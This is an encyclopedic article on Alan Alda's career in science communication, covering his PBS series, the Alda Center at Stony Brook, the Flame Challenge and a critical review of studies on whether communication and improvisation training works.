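# Alan Alda as a Science Communicator and Adviser to the Future of Life Institute

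## From acting to presenting science on television

Alan Alda (born 1936) is an American actor, writer and director best known as Hawkeye Pierce, the army surgeon in the television comedy M\*A\*S\*H (1972–1983). Since 1993 he has had a second career in science communication. It began with a television series and later included a training centre for scientists at Stony Brook University in New York, an interview podcast and a place on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. Alda has no scientific training. As a boy he mixed toothpaste with his mother's face powder to see whether it would explode, but he grew up, as he recalled in Scientific American's *Alan Alda Communicates Science* (2013), with the common belief that a person belonged either to the arts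 or to the sciences. He chose the arts and has regretted not learning more science ever since. From his twenties he read every issue of *Scientific American* cover to cover.

His other preparation was improvisation, unscripted acting in which each player must attend and respond to the others. As a young actor, Alda joined Compass, a cabaret company in the basement of a hotel where John F. Kennedy held press conferences. Reporters who had questioned Kennedy in the morning came down at night and asked Alda, who was playing Kennedy and had not yet seen the news, some of the same questions. Alda told Maximum Fun (2022), the producer of the radio show *Bullseye*, that he did this comedy without much training. He got that training at Second City, where the director Paul Sills spent about six months taking a small group of actors through the handbook of his mother, Viola Spolin. Her exercises have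 strict rules. In one, a player must work out what imaginary object the other player is handling, and handle it too, while talking about something else. This takes so much attention that the player has none left to worry about how he looks. Alda credits the exercises with changing him as a person as well as an actor.

### Scientific American Frontiers

*Scientific American Frontiers* was a documentary series on PBS, the American public television network, and a companion to the magazine. Woodie Flowers, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hosted the series when it started in October 1990. Most episodes consisted of three short films. Subjects in the last season included obesity surgery, the research submarine Alvin, the minds of chimpanzees, hydrogen fuel and robots.

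The producers approached Alda by letter. He guessed that they wanted a familiar face to welcome the viewers and then read a narration off camera, which did not interest him. He asked to interview the scientists himself, partly because, as he explained in Scientific American's *Alan Alda's Human Spark* (2010), an interview would give him a whole day with them. The producers took a risk in agreeing, since he had hardly ever interviewed anyone. The programme gained a presenter who did not yet understand the work and tried to understand it on camera. Alda still read narration to the end, and in the later episodes he used it to explain much of the anatomy and engineering, so Caltech, where he later ran a workshop, overstates the change a little when it says that the format changed completely.

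Alda presented *Scientific American Frontiers* for eleven and a half years, though published figures vary from eleven years to more than twenty. AllMovie's entry for the series dates his debut to 13 October 1993, in the fourth season's opening episode, on bionics. PBS's *Alan Alda in Scientific American Frontiers* lists the final season as running from 19 January to 13 April 2005. His run covered twelve seasons and 81 of the 96 episodes, so "eleven years" and "twelve years" are both fair roundings. Caltech's figure of fourteen years, and the fifteen that Lucibella gives in an interview for the American Physical Society, fit the whole series, including Flowers's three seasons. The "over 20 years" given in the *Bullseye* broadcast is wrong, as is an end date of 2007.

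### The interview as conversation

Alda came to each laboratory without a list of questions. He told the actress Marlo Thomas that he never asked anything he knew the answer to (Thomas, in *The Givers*), and he kept asking until he understood. In his view, a journalist's job is to absorb the material and pass it on to the audience, whereas he tried to understand just enough for the scientist to explain it to them.

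Scientists who explained their work to Alda could see when he was puzzled and rephrase until he understood. When they spoke to the camera, they could carry on for some time after losing the audience. According to Alda, scientists dropped the jargon and their voices grew warmer as they tried to make him understand. When a scientist turned to the lens and began to lecture, Alda pulled him back, sometimes physically.

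Presenting took practice. Early on, Alda admired a solar panel built to power a car and said it was amazing that the team had done it all with off-the-shelf parts. The scientist, crestfallen, replied that his team had made the parts. Alda then laid a friendly hand on the panel, and the scientist asked him not to touch it because he might ruin it. From this, Alda learned to turn his assumptions into questions.

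"Cybersenses", a late episode first broadcast on 6 April 2005, shows the method at length. The educational video website CosmoLearning carries the transcript. The second half takes place at the University of Southern California, where the surgeon Mark Humayun has implanted an array of sixteen electrodes in the eye of Terry Byland, who has been blind for eleven years. A small camera in Byland's glasses feeds a computer, which drives the electrodes. Alda first asks whether Byland will see either a dark spot or a light spot when an electrode switches on. His guess is nearly right, and Humayun corrects it. Most patients see a black spot at low current, he says, and the spot turns white as the current rises. His team can therefore use the electrodes like the lights of a scoreboard to make shapes.

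Byland then has to say whether a bar of light on the wall is vertical or horizontal. Alda follows the test on a monitor, where distinct dots stand for the active electrodes, and asks whether he is seeing the bar more clearly than Byland is. Humayun replies that Alda probably is, because current spreads from the electrodes and the spots blend. He adds that some reorganisation and learning may have to happen in an area that has not seen for a while. Alda takes this to mean that he can interpret the dots more easily than Byland could without practice. Humayun then compares it to how different a person's handwriting looks at first after their arm has been in a sling. He explains his technical remark in plain terms because Alda has said aloud how he understood it.

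Alda also puts on goggles that simulate the implant. With sixteen squares of light, he can tell that Humayun's hand is moving left and right. With 1,024, the number Humayun hopes to reach in a later device, Alda makes out a face, reads a sign, and shouts to Byland that he is going to love it. The narration includes a reminder that the simulated squares are far sharper than the fuzzy blobs Byland reports, without which Alda's enthusiasm would have oversold the device.

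Humayun never starts lecturing in the broadcast, though, so it doesn't show Alda drawing him back into conversation. The film is also edited, and Humayun may well talk this way to everyone. The best source for a real lapse into lecturing is a story Alda told at a scientific meeting in Chicago, which an audience member retold in Scientific American's *Alan Alda’s Quest to Put Story to Science*. A young scientist was talking to Alda warmly and clearly until something he said reminded him of a lecture he had once given. He then turned to the camera and continued in a scripted monotone. Alda briefly drew him back into conversation, but the scientist delivered the rest to the camera.

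So the method could fail even when Alda was present, and most scientists would have to manage without him. He concluded that scientists could learn the skill themselves through improvisation, and this became the idea behind the centre at Stony Brook.

### The Human Spark

By his own count, Alda interviewed some 700 scientists. As *Frontiers* came to an end, one of its producers, Graham Chedd, reminded him that the crew had often spent evenings on the road discussing what distinguishes humans from other animals. Alda could not remember any such discussions but liked the idea. *The Human Spark* gave three one-hour programmes to that question, whereas *Frontiers* had moved from one topic to the next within minutes. PBS showed them on 6, 13 and 20 January 2010, the dates that the podcast host Steve Mirsky announced in *Alan Alda Looks for "The Human Spark"*. The first programme looked at fossils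 and artefacts, the second at living chimpanzees, and the third at the human brain.

According to PBS's summary, the first programme is about why our ancestors "got the Spark" while the Neanderthals, who had left Africa for Europe much earlier, did not. Much of the evidence comes from small objects such as beads. Researchers had made copies of ancient beads to find out how long each one took, reasoning that people don't put so much effort into things that don't matter to them. The beads had been sewn onto clothing "like sequins", said Alda, who spent his early childhood in burlesque theatres. Some of the materials came from far away, which suggests trade.

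Over lunch in a French town, Alda asked the archaeologist Randy White of New York University why modern humans had outlasted the Neanderthals. White answered that modern humans were more innovative. When Alda objected that everyone else was telling him it was sociability, White replied that innovation was impossible without sociability. As Alda retells the argument, a gifted Neanderthal might invent a better hand axe, but the invention would probably die with its inventor because the population was thin and its members did not watch and teach one another much. The explanation is attractive, but it is a lot to infer from a few beads. Alda was also careful with it. He mentioned an estimate of around 10,000 Neanderthals in all of Europe but added that he was not sure of the figure.

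For the second programme, Alda sat with the primatologist Brian Hare beside the glass wall of a chimpanzee enclosure. They were discussing theory of mind, the ability to work out what another individual is thinking, when a full-grown male threw himself against the glass three or four times, about an inch from Alda's face. Alda reported afterwards that chimpanzees seem to have some theory of mind, but that humans can follow several levels of it, such as what one person thinks another believes about a third. One scientist put the limit at about five levels. Alda also took part in experiments on teaching and cooperation.

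The third programme was about the search for these abilities in the brain, and researchers scanned Alda's. Scanners had never troubled him before, but this time the team forgot to give him the emergency squeeze bulb, and he had an anxiety attack inside the tube. Nobody in the control room was looking at him, so he waved his legs until the cameraman noticed. By then the researchers had enough pictures. A scan can show which regions are active while a person thinks about other people, but showing that those regions make humans unique requires a comparison with other species.

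In advance publicity from PBS (2009), Alda said his biggest surprise was how close science had come to being able to say "this is it". But when he spoke to *Scientific American*'s staff in the week of the premiere, he talked first about how near he now felt to other animals, which can do many of the things humans do, to a lesser extent. This second account fits the evidence in the programmes better. The series won a Kavli Science Journalism Award from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

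### Brains on Trial, the stage and the World Science Festival

Alda and Chedd made one more series together, *Brains on Trial*, about the use of brain science in the justice system. PBS showed its two one-hour programmes in September 2013. Alda was fascinated by the research but worried that courts might adopt it before it was useful and fair.

Alda had meanwhile been putting scientists on the stage. *QED* is a play about Richard Feynman, the Caltech physicist who was also celebrated for explaining physics. Alda thought Feynman's books could become a play and took the idea to the director Gordon Davidson, and they asked Peter Parnell to write it. They expected a script in a year, but it took six because, Alda said, Feynman "was so many people". Kip Thorne and other physicists at Caltech sat with Alda and made drawings to explain the physics he would have to talk about as Feynman. He played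 the part in Los Angeles and then on Broadway, in 2001 and 2002. He told Lucibella he wanted tens of thousands of people to encounter Feynman's way of thinking, which he found contagious. Feynman had once shown that he could tell by smell which book in a bookcase his friends had handled, and decades later Alda tried the same thing with his grandchildren.

Alda wrote *Radiance*, a play about Marie Curie. He worked on it for at least five years, saw it staged in Los Angeles and then rewrote much of it before a London production. He also sits on the board of the World Science Festival in New York, according to his Stony Brook University biography, *Alan Alda*.

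### What the programmes did for their audience

Ratings and reviews show how many people watched and what critics thought, but not whether Alda's television work improved public understanding of science. Measuring that would require testing viewers before and after they watched, and preferably comparing them with similar people who watched something else.

There are some signs that *Frontiers* influenced its viewers. In "Cybersenses" Alda meets Kelley Flynn, a deaf girl whose cochlear implant the programme had filmed three years earlier, and Marilyn Neault, who first switched the implant on. Neault tells him that families in her waiting room used to recognise Kelley from television and say the programme had given them the confidence to choose an implant for their own child. That is a large effect for a science documentary, but Neault was speaking on the programme and gave no numbers, and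 parents who had watched and decided against an implant had little reason to be in her waiting room. The same limits apply to the accounts of young viewers who grew up, went into science and returned as guests to say that *Frontiers* had inspired them.

Rockman's *Media-based Learning in Informal Science* (2007), a review of the field, found that most research on learning from science media was tied to grant-funded programmes. *The Human Spark* was one such programme, with $1,226,551 from the National Science Foundation. Its project description, held by InformalScience, an archive of such work, included plans to evaluate both the series and its website. *The Human Spark Outreach*, an April 2010 report by the independent evaluator Barbara Flagg, has a narrower scope. It covers how local PBS stations and science museums worked together on events around the series, and what audiences those events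 drew.

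## The Alda Center at Stony Brook University

### How the centre began

Alda suggested to one university president after another that they teach science students to explain research to the public. None took up the idea until he met Shirley Strum Kenny, then president of Stony Brook University on Long Island. He asked her whether a university could produce accomplished scientists who were also accomplished communicators, and she was interested. The Star Tribune's *With improv, scientists get into the act of better communication* (2015) gives 2007 as the year of the meeting, while TBR News Media's *Alan Alda turns 80, dedicates second act to science* gives 2006.

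Alda tried improvisation with 20 graduate engineering students at the University of Southern California, in 2008 according to the Star Tribune. The students talked briefly about their work, did three hours of exercises and then talked about it again. Alda thought the first talks were "OK" and the difference in the second striking. But he was judging a test of his own idea, and most people give a talk better the second time.

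Alda also met several people from Stony Brook in East Hampton, including Howard Schneider, the dean of the journalism school. Schneider says the centre's creation story begins with this "porch meeting". The group then looked at other institutions and found occasional courses and workshops, but apparently no centre devoted entirely to helping scientists communicate with the public.

The university applied for federal money with help from Congressmen Tim Bishop and Steve Israel. TBR News Media puts the grant at $220,000 and describes it as the seed money that led to the opening in 2009. The Alda Center's timeline lists $250,000 from the US Department of Education in 2010. If these are the same grant, the centre opened before the award and one of the sums is wrong.

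Stony Brook University opened the Center for Communicating Science in 2009 as part of its School of Journalism, with two other Long Island institutions, Brookhaven National Laboratory and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, as partners. Graduate students took pilot courses that year. In 2013 the university renamed the centre after Alda, and a gala raised $2 million for it.

### What Alda did and what others did

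Alda co-founded the centre. Lucibella credits him with founding it, but the university created it and other people ran it. Alda supplied the idea, found a university president who would listen and, from the summer of 2009, trained drama coaches to adapt Viola Spolin's exercises for scientists. He became a visiting professor of journalism. Fox News reported in 2013 that he taught no regular course but often spoke at the centre's conferences and workshops. He sometimes led sessions. He also sat on the advisory board and recruited others to it, including Louise Leakey, who studies human evolution. He has raised money for the centre, including by auctioning the boots and dog tags he wore in M\*A\*S\*H for $125,000.

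Schneider first housed the centre in his school. Elizabeth Bass, its first director, built up its teaching. Valeri Lantz-Gefroh, a theatre professor at Stony Brook, directed the improvisation and taught many of the early workshops. Laura Lindenfeld became executive director in 2016 and still holds the post. That year the centre began working with researchers who study science communication, and in 2018 it partnered with George Mason University to study its own training.

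### Inside a workshop

The centre's training, which it calls the Alda Method, combines improvisation exercises with practice in shaping a message for a particular audience. Alda sees the main obstacle as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a subject deeply forget what it is like not to know it. The Statesman, Stony Brook's student newspaper, described how he demonstrated this at a lecture in February 2015. A volunteer, who could hear the melody in her head, tapped out the rhythm of a song on the podium and expected most of the audience to recognise it. The audience heard only the taps, and Alda estimated that at most 20 to 25 per cent recognised the song.

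Scientists who have been told about the curse still can't hear what the audience hears. They have to watch their listeners, and many are afraid to. Young scientists have told Alda that they overcome their nerves by looking over the audience's heads. He advises the opposite, and told Walsh (2015), in *Important Role of Communication in Advancing Science*, that a speaker who treats the audience as fellow players can look them in the eye and enjoy their company. Improvisation gives scientists practice at this.

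Workshops range from a few hours to five days, and many begin with participants describing their research as they normally would. Grushkin watched fifteen doctoral students do this at Cold Spring Harbor in 2010 and reported in *Try acting like a scientist* that their talks were stilted and confused. Some students mumbled, and others addressed the wall behind the audience. One complained that having to dumb the work down felt almost insulting.

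The mirror exercise comes early in many sessions. Two people stand face to face, one moves, and the other copies the movement as it happens. Moran's *Alan Alda Center Teaches Scientists to Connect* describes 14 scientists at Boston University doing this in silence, waving their arms, balancing on one leg and turning in circles. The pair should be so synchronised that an onlooker can't tell who is leading. If the movements are too quick or complicated, the partner can't keep up, so the leader has to keep watching the partner and slow down. A speaker has the same responsibility towards a listener who is falling behind. In The World's *What happens when you give scientists comedy improv lessons* (2015), Lantz-Gefroh said that scientists learn to notice when something isn't working and adjust on the spot, without feeling that they have failed. One medical student drew on the mirror exercise when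 he had to give a patient bad news.

The time-traveller game requires the same attention to words. One player comes from the past, and the other has two minutes to explain a modern object. In *Alan Alda’s Solution to Eroding Trust in Science*, Loftus (2026) describes watching the game at a two-day workshop for 16 academics at the University at Albany. Kendra Smith-Howard, an environmental historian, chose to play someone from the 1500s. Kristen Corbosiero, an atmospheric scientist, told her about an invention that carried a person's voice through the air to listeners anywhere on Earth. Smith-Howard asked whether it was like a bird. Corbosiero had avoided technical terms but still relied on something her listener didn't know. The instructor, Kim Stauffer, told the group to think of anyone outside their own line of research as a time traveller.

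Other games involve the participants' research. In "Who am I?", one player talks to another as if they had a particular relationship, and the onlookers have to guess what it is. In a session Alda led at Stony Brook, Martha Furie, a professor of pathology, talked about her work on Lyme disease in a tone of furious disdain. The onlookers guessed that she had caught the disease herself or had just missed out on tenure. She was actually pretending to address a long-lost sister who had stolen her husband. Alda pointed out that she was suddenly talking about her work in a way she never had before.

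Participants then return to their own explanations. At Albany, in an exercise called "half-life", they cut a short pitch to one minute, then 30 seconds, then 15. Each cut made them decide what the listener most needed. At Cold Spring Harbor, the doctoral students explained their research again to imaginary audiences, one to a child and another to a congressional committee. The rest of the group tried to guess each audience and was right every time.

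Grushkin called this a remarkable transformation, and it is the clearest before-and-after example in any published account of a workshop. The guesses show that the students had changed their manner to suit a listener, which they hadn't managed in the morning. But the people guessing were fellow doctoral students, so the guesses don't show whether a real child would have understood.

Moran's account of the Boston workshop has a clearer contrast, but it came before the improvisation. Four non-scientists tried and failed to understand the abstract of a paper on Ebola by the virologist John Connor. Connor then asked them how many wanted to get Ebola, said that he didn't either, and went on to explain his work. A deputy police chief summed it up correctly: some people can fight the virus off and others can't, and Connor wants to know how to tell them apart. Since Connor could evidently explain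 his work this way already, the example illustrates what the training aims for but can't count as a result of it.

Not everyone likes the games. Some of the Boston scientists found them "a little too touchy-feely", and one participant at Albany asked what the group was going to achieve. Several of the Albany academics had a more serious complaint about "yes, and", the rule that an actor accepts whatever a partner has said and builds on it. They thought it insincere to say something just to appease someone. They had a point, since a scientist can't agree with a false claim to keep a conversation pleasant. Offstage, the rule makes more sense as advice to keep talking. Lisa Baranik, who studies chronic pain and once scared off a yoga instructor with unsolicited advice about back pain, plans to use it that way when people disagree with her.

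### The Flame Challenge

When Alda was 11, he asked a teacher what a flame was. She answered "oxidation", which gave him a name but left him as puzzled as before. He told the story in the journal *Science* in 2012 and invited scientists to give a better answer. The centre ran this as a contest, with sponsorship from the American Chemical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and 11-year-olds judged the entries.

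More than 6,000 children judged the first contest, according to PBS's *How Would You Explain a Flame?* (2023). They chose an animated video by Ben Ames, a doctoral student in quantum physics at the University of Innsbruck in Austria, that explains how clashing atoms create fire. From 2013 the contest had separate winners for videos and written answers. Children also picked the questions, and over the next six years they asked about time, colour, sleep, sound, energy and climate. The question about colour drew nearly 27,000 judges from countries including Pakistan, Madagascar and Argentina, according to Lab Manager's *Alan Alda Announces Winners of Stony Brook University’s Flame Challenge* (2014).

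The organisers checked entries for accuracy before sending them to schools. Each class then compared and voted on several, and the finalists went back to the classrooms for a last round. This division of labour was sensible, because children know when they can't follow an explanation but can't tell whether it is right. Their votes recorded which answer they preferred, which is not quite the same as how much they learned from it. Bass told Walsh that hearing several attempts at the same question also helped the children see science as a way of trying to know things.

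The last contest took place in 2018. The Alda Center's *The Flame Challenge* attributes the gap in 2019 to unspecified circumstances and the later gaps to the difficulty of organising a competition during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Honours for science communication

Alda had won awards for this work before the centre existed. The Council of Scientific Society Presidents gave him its Carl Sagan Award for Public Understanding of Science in 1998, and the National Science Board gave him its Public Service Award in 2006 for his "contagious enthusiasm" in bringing complex science to all audiences.

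Alda received three more honours in 2014. He won the American Chemical Society's Grady-Stack Award, which goes to people who have increased public understanding of chemistry through television, film, books, lectures and other media. American Chemical Society's *Raychelle Burks, Ph.D., wins ACS’ Grady-Stack award for science communication* (2019) names Isaac Asimov as another winner. The Society for Technical Communication, or STC, made Alda an Honorary Fellow for promoting good scientific communication and teaching scientists to communicate simply. Its citation mentions the Flame Challenge and the centre. The American Physical Society elected him a fellow for his contributions to science education and communication.

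The most prestigious is the Public Welfare Medal, which Alda received in 2016. It is the highest award of the National Academy of Sciences, which has presented it since 1914 to honor the use of science for the public good. Carl Sagan won it in 1994 and Neil deGrasse Tyson in 2015. The Academy cited Alda for applying an actor's skills to communicating science on television and stage, and for teaching scientists "innovative techniques" for telling their own stories.

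In February 2021 the Kavli Foundation, which supports scientific research, gave Alda its Distinguished Kavli Science Communicator award for his work in science communication, which *Alan Alda and the Art of Communicating Science* (Kavli Foundation, 2021) calls pioneering. He was its first recipient, according to the World Science Festival (2021). The New York Academy of Sciences also gave him its first Lifetime Achievement Award for Communicating Science.

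None of these honours came from an association of science writers. The closest is the AAAS Kavli Science Journalism Award for *The Human Spark*, which a scientific society administers. Some of the bodies that honoured Alda had ties to the centre, so they knew the work at first hand but were not disinterested judges of it. The Kavli Foundation had funded the centre since 2013, the American Chemical Society had sponsored the Flame Challenge, and the National Academy of Sciences had hosted the centre's programmes in 2015.

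### Growth to 2026

The centre began with a few courses for Stony Brook's own students. Its instructors started travelling in 2010, and from 2013 it also trained doctors and other health workers to talk to patients. By 2015 all Stony Brook medical students received ten hours of training, and two graduate programmes required the centre's classes. Alda wanted other universities to teach the subject as well, and by then Dartmouth College, the University of Vermont, the Robert Wood Johnson Medical School and the American Chemical Society had become affiliates.

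Novim's *2018 AJN Awards*, which gave Alda a prize for science awareness, put the number of doctors and scientists trained at more than 11,000. By June 2026 it was more than 35,000, according to Loftus. That is an average of roughly 3,000 people a year since 2018, compared with about 1,200 a year before. The center usually has a waiting list of several months, and its clients include NASA, Stanford University and the drug company AstraZeneca. The totals don't show how much training each person had, and someone who spent one afternoon on the mirror exercise may be counted the same as someone who came for a week.

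Private foundations paid for much of the expansion. The Kavli Foundation's first grant, in 2013, came with a three-day workshop at Cornell University and led to a series for university leaders. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave money in 2017, and the Simons, Gates and Packard foundations and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative supported the centre in 2018. Federal money has gone to research as well as training. In 2022 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration granted the centre's faculty half a million dollars to study how to engage and protect people vulnerable to extreme weather.

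The centre moved its teaching online in 2020. That year, it and Stony Brook's communication department also introduced an advanced graduate certificate in science communication. A master's degree followed in 2021. Since then the centre has added programmes on climate and on leadership for women in science, and one that prepares forensic experts to testify in court.

In 2025 Lindenfeld and her co-authors published *Science Communication for Scientists*, a free textbook that the centre describes as the first of its kind. The same year, the centre launched a year-long Research Leadership Academy for the State University of New York (SUNY), the public system that includes Stony Brook, with support from the Henry Luce Foundation. *SUNY, Alan Alda Center Expand Research Leadership Academy* (Gasparino, 2026) announced the academy's expansion in August 2026.

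The centre's newest partner is the RHET AI Center at the University of Tübingen in Germany. The two have been exploring artificial intelligence and communication together since 2026. The RHET AI Center is a research consortium launched in 2021 to study how AI affects science communication. Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *RHET AI Center Enters Second Funding Phase* reports a further €2.2 million from the Volkswagen Foundation for the next three years. The consortium's scientific director, Markus Gottschling, works on how generative AI is changing rhetoric and science communication. He became a Distinguished Fellow at the Alda Center in 2026, according to the University of Tübingen's *Dr. Markus Gottschling*.

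Alda now presents the training as a remedy for distrust as well as for jargon. He told Loftus that the stakes have risen because people can't agree on basic facts vital to their health and safety. Loftus replies that it isn't clear the classes are helping, and cites Pew Research Center polls in which the share of Americans who see science's effect on society as mostly positive fell from 73 per cent in 2019 to 61 per cent in January 2026. But a national poll is a poor test of the workshops, because even 35,000 trained scientists are a small influence compared with everything else that shaped opinion in those years, including a pandemic.

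## What studies show about training scientists to communicate

The Alda Center bases its training on the idea that clarity and empathy are "teachable skills". Alda also claims that improvisation teaches them. Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the other. A course without improvisation might help scientists communicate more clearly, and improvisation might make doctors better listeners without making a chemist easier to follow.

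### Alda's case for improvisation

Alda sets out his argument in *If I Understood You, Would I Have This Look on My Face?* (2017). One of his examples is a dentist who held a scalpel inches from his face, warned him of "tethering", and barked the word again when Alda asked what it meant. The dentist then cut the tissue that joins the upper lip to the gum. A couple of weeks later, when Alda smiled in a film scene, the director of photography told him he was sneering. In Hidden Brain's *Alan Alda Wants Us To Have Better Conversations* (2018), Alda contrasts the dentist with a doctor in Chile, who told him that some of his intestine had gone bad and that they had to cut out the bad part and sew the two good ends together. The doctor watched Alda's face to see whether he understood.

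Alda himself once failed to notice that he was losing a listener. When his six-year-old grandson asked how a spiky tree had got that way, Alda talked about evolution for 45 minutes. The next day the boy had another question, and when his cousin suggested asking Grandpa, the boy said, "I'm not making that mistake again."

Alda recommends improvisation because players have to notice what their partners do to carry on. His first evidence was his afternoon with engineering students at the University of Southern California. Cole (2017) also describes it in *Our Deplorable Selves*. Cole, a science writer who teaches there, had thought Alda's plan was "nuts". She found the first talks stiff and mostly unintelligible. After the games, the students abandoned their slides and looked at the audience, and one who had described her research in the passive voice now told her own story. Cole's initial scepticism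 makes her a better witness than Alda, but she had taken part in the games and knew which talks followed them.

The book also describes an exercise for people who can't get to an improvisation class, which is to silently name the emotions they see in other people's faces. Alda (2017), in *Alda Alda on Empathy*, writes that when he did this he seemed to listen more intently and felt calmer, but that someone would have to do a study to find out whether it built empathy. The psychologist Matthew Lerner did a study in which he tested Alda with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Alda's empathy score was lower after a week of naming emotions than before.

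Lerner also gave a group of people a standard empathy test before and after a week of practice. Alda told Big Think that people who did the exercise a hundred times improved considerably, while those who did it twice hardly changed. Noticing someone's hair or eye colour worked too. This is encouraging, but if the participants chose how often to practise, the most motivated may have improved for other reasons. The study also did not test improvisation or the ability to explain science.

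### Participants' own ratings

Most evaluations survey the people who took the training. From 2012 to 2016, the Alda Center taught an elective for medical, nursing and dental students in six weekly three-hour sessions. All 76 students from the first two years evaluated the course. Seventy-three gave it the top mark, and all said they would recommend it. Based on this feedback, the medical school added similar teaching to its standard curriculum. But the students had chosen the elective and nobody scored their communication, so the evaluations measure satisfaction rather than skill.

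Preis, Bojsza and colleagues (2021), in *Medical improvisation improves communication skills among healthcare professionals*, studied a two-hour Alda Center workshop for the anaesthesiology staff of a large teaching hospital. Attendance was compulsory, so the participants weren't just enthusiasts. Of 138 staff, 132 rated themselves on eight skills immediately before and after the workshop. Their average rating rose, and the largest gains were in listening, non-verbal communication and awareness of their own part in a conversation. Those gains were around 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is fairly small.

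The study's design does not fully support the claim in its title. It had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that answering the first questionnaire may have affected the answers to the second. They call for independent assessments. They also found that only people who had felt engaged in the workshop improved. But participants rated their engagement and their new skills at the same time, so someone who had enjoyed the workshop may have rated both generously.

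The centre then planned a larger evaluation. *A mixed-methods program evaluation of the Alda Healthcare Experience* (Preis, Dobias and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme for about 550 staff in five departments of Stony Brook University Hospital. Staff still waiting for the workshop would serve as the comparison group, and staff would again rate their own communication. In August 2024 the evaluation team told Stony Brook Medicine (2024) that the programme had produced lasting improvements in how participants communicated.

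*Reducing Burnout by Improving Interprofessional Communication* (2026) probably comes from this programme, since Stony Brook lists it among its research and the measures match the plan. At a long-term follow-up, 175 hospital workers rated their communication skills higher than before training and reported less burnout. These results compare the workers with their own earlier answers, and if the training began in 2022, as planned, burnout may have been easing anyway as the pandemic receded.

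Two recent studies of improvisation outside the Alda Center also relied on what students said about themselves. Kukora, Batell and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Improvisation Training on Medical Students' Experience with Medical Communication*, found that students who had trained before their hospital placements reported immediate benefits and, in some areas, lasting ones. *New study proves virtual improv is an accessible way*, from the University of Wisconsin Department of Medicine, describes a randomised trial of online improvisation. Students in the improvisation group reported becoming better at seeing other people's perspectives and expressing emotion. Randomisation prevented enthusiasts from choosing the course, but the students still knew they had taken it, which may have affected their answers.

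### Willingness to engage the public

Training might also get more scientists to speak in public. Copple, Bennett and colleagues surveyed randomly selected scientists at member universities of the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research institutions, for *Contribution of Training to Scientists' Public Engagement Intentions* (2020). The survey covered communication training in general, not the Alda Center's, although the centre's director, Laura Lindenfeld, was one of the researchers.

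The researchers tested four ways in which training might make scientists more willing to engage: greater confidence in their own skills, a stronger belief that engagement achieves something, a sense that colleagues approve of it, and better attitudes towards the audience. For each factor, they multiplied its association with training by its association with willingness. Only confidence and attitudes towards the audience linked training to willingness in this way. Training was also directly associated with willingness.

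Stony Brook University's *Indirect Effects of SciComm Training*, a summary of a webinar on the findings, goes further and says that half a day of training helped and that more was better. A single survey can't show that the training caused these benefits, because scientists who already enjoy talking to the public are more likely to sign up. The same problem affects Canzoneri (2018), who found that scientists who had been through a longer training programme were highly committed to public outreach. Scientists who are willing to speak to the public may also still be hard to understand.

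### Ratings by audiences

*Assessment by Audiences Shows Little Effect of Science Communication Training* (Rubega, Burgio and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful test of whether listeners notice a difference after scientists are trained. Between 2016 and 2018, 29 young scientists, all but one of them graduate students, took a 15-week course at the University of Connecticut that involved about 75 hours of work. They learned to cut jargon and to use stories and analogies, and journalism students interviewed each of them twice on video. The researchers matched each trainee with a graduate student who did not take the course. The pairs had the same gender and first language, and were matched as closely as possible by field, year of study and previous training.

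At the start and end of the semester, everyone had up to three minutes to answer the question "How does the scientific process work?" on camera. Undergraduates then rated the speakers' clarity, engagement and credibility on 16 seven-point scales. Each undergraduate saw one video, chosen at random, and most videos had ten or more ratings.

The trainees' scores rose by about a fifth to a quarter of a point. The untrained students' scores rose almost as much, and the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from zero. Without the comparison group, the course would have appeared to work slightly. *Speaking about science*, by Clarkson, Houghton and colleagues, evaluated a student-run course at the University of Washington. Both the students and outside reviewers saw improvement, but these results warrant caution because the study compared the students only with their own earlier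 performance.

The Connecticut result is strong evidence about one intensive course but weaker evidence about the Alda Method, because the instructors had no expertise in improvisation and did not use it. For the test, speakers also delivered a monologue to a camera, the situation in which Alda's interviewees on *Scientific American Frontiers* used to slip into lecturing. With no listener present, a scientist who had learned to watch a listener's face could not have shown that skill.

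In *What Did They Learn?* (2022), Capers, Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues re-examined the same videos for changes in the trainees that the ratings hadn't captured, and found small ones. The trainees used jargon an average of 3.3 times per talk after the course, down from 4.7, while the untrained students barely changed. The trainees' sentences were no simpler. By one researcher's count, the number of trainees who used a story, metaphor or analogy rose from 17 to 22 of the 29, but that increase could easily be chance.

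Two studies of medical students come closer to testing improvisation itself. *Development of an empathy and clarity rating scale* (Terregino, Copeland and colleagues, 2019) used recordings of first-year students at Rutgers interviewing actors who played patients. The Alda Center had inspired the approach, and its improvisation director was one of the researchers. Eleven students with about nine hours of improvisation scored higher than twelve from an earlier year who had none. Another twelve, with about three hours, did not score significantly higher than those with none. The nine-hour group had volunteered for the extra six hours, so they may have been better communicators from the start.

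*Improv to improve medical student communication* (2021) reports a study with a stronger design, though it didn't test an Alda Center course. Researchers randomly assigned 50 teams, totaling 188 students, to either 45 minutes of improvisation or no extra training just before they met an actor playing a patient. The actors, who didn't know which teams had trained, rated the 20 improvisation teams as more empathetic and better at listening carefully than the other 30. This is the best evidence here that improvisation can change how a speaker comes across. But the actors gave their ratings straight after the session, so the improvisation may have served only as a brief warm-up, and the students were talking to patients, not explaining research.

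### Why trainees and audiences disagree

The Connecticut trainees rated themselves higher than their audience did. Their median self-rating for clarity was 5.60 out of 7, against 4.76 from the undergraduates. The figures for engagement were 5.37 and 3.40. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap isn't an exact measure of overconfidence. For instance, trainees rated whether they could engage a public audience, while the undergraduates rated whether one short talk had kept their attention.

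Even so, confidence is a poor guide to performance. *Comparison of the medical students' perceived self-efficacy* cites a review in which doctors' self-assessments were positively associated with observers' assessments in only 7 of 20 studies. *Training in communication skills for self-efficacy of health professionals*, another review, includes a trial in which trained staff were much more confident than untrained staff afterward but performed no better in an observed test. In another of its trials, both confidence and observed performance improved.

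Capers and colleagues think trainees confuse understanding a technique with being able to use it. Their trainees knew the question for the final video months in advance and had learned ways to prepare for it, yet they seemed to make up their answers on the spot. Teachers can be wrong too. The Connecticut instructors would have rated most of their students as significantly improved, so any trainer's impression of a before-and-after session, including Alda's, may also be wrong.

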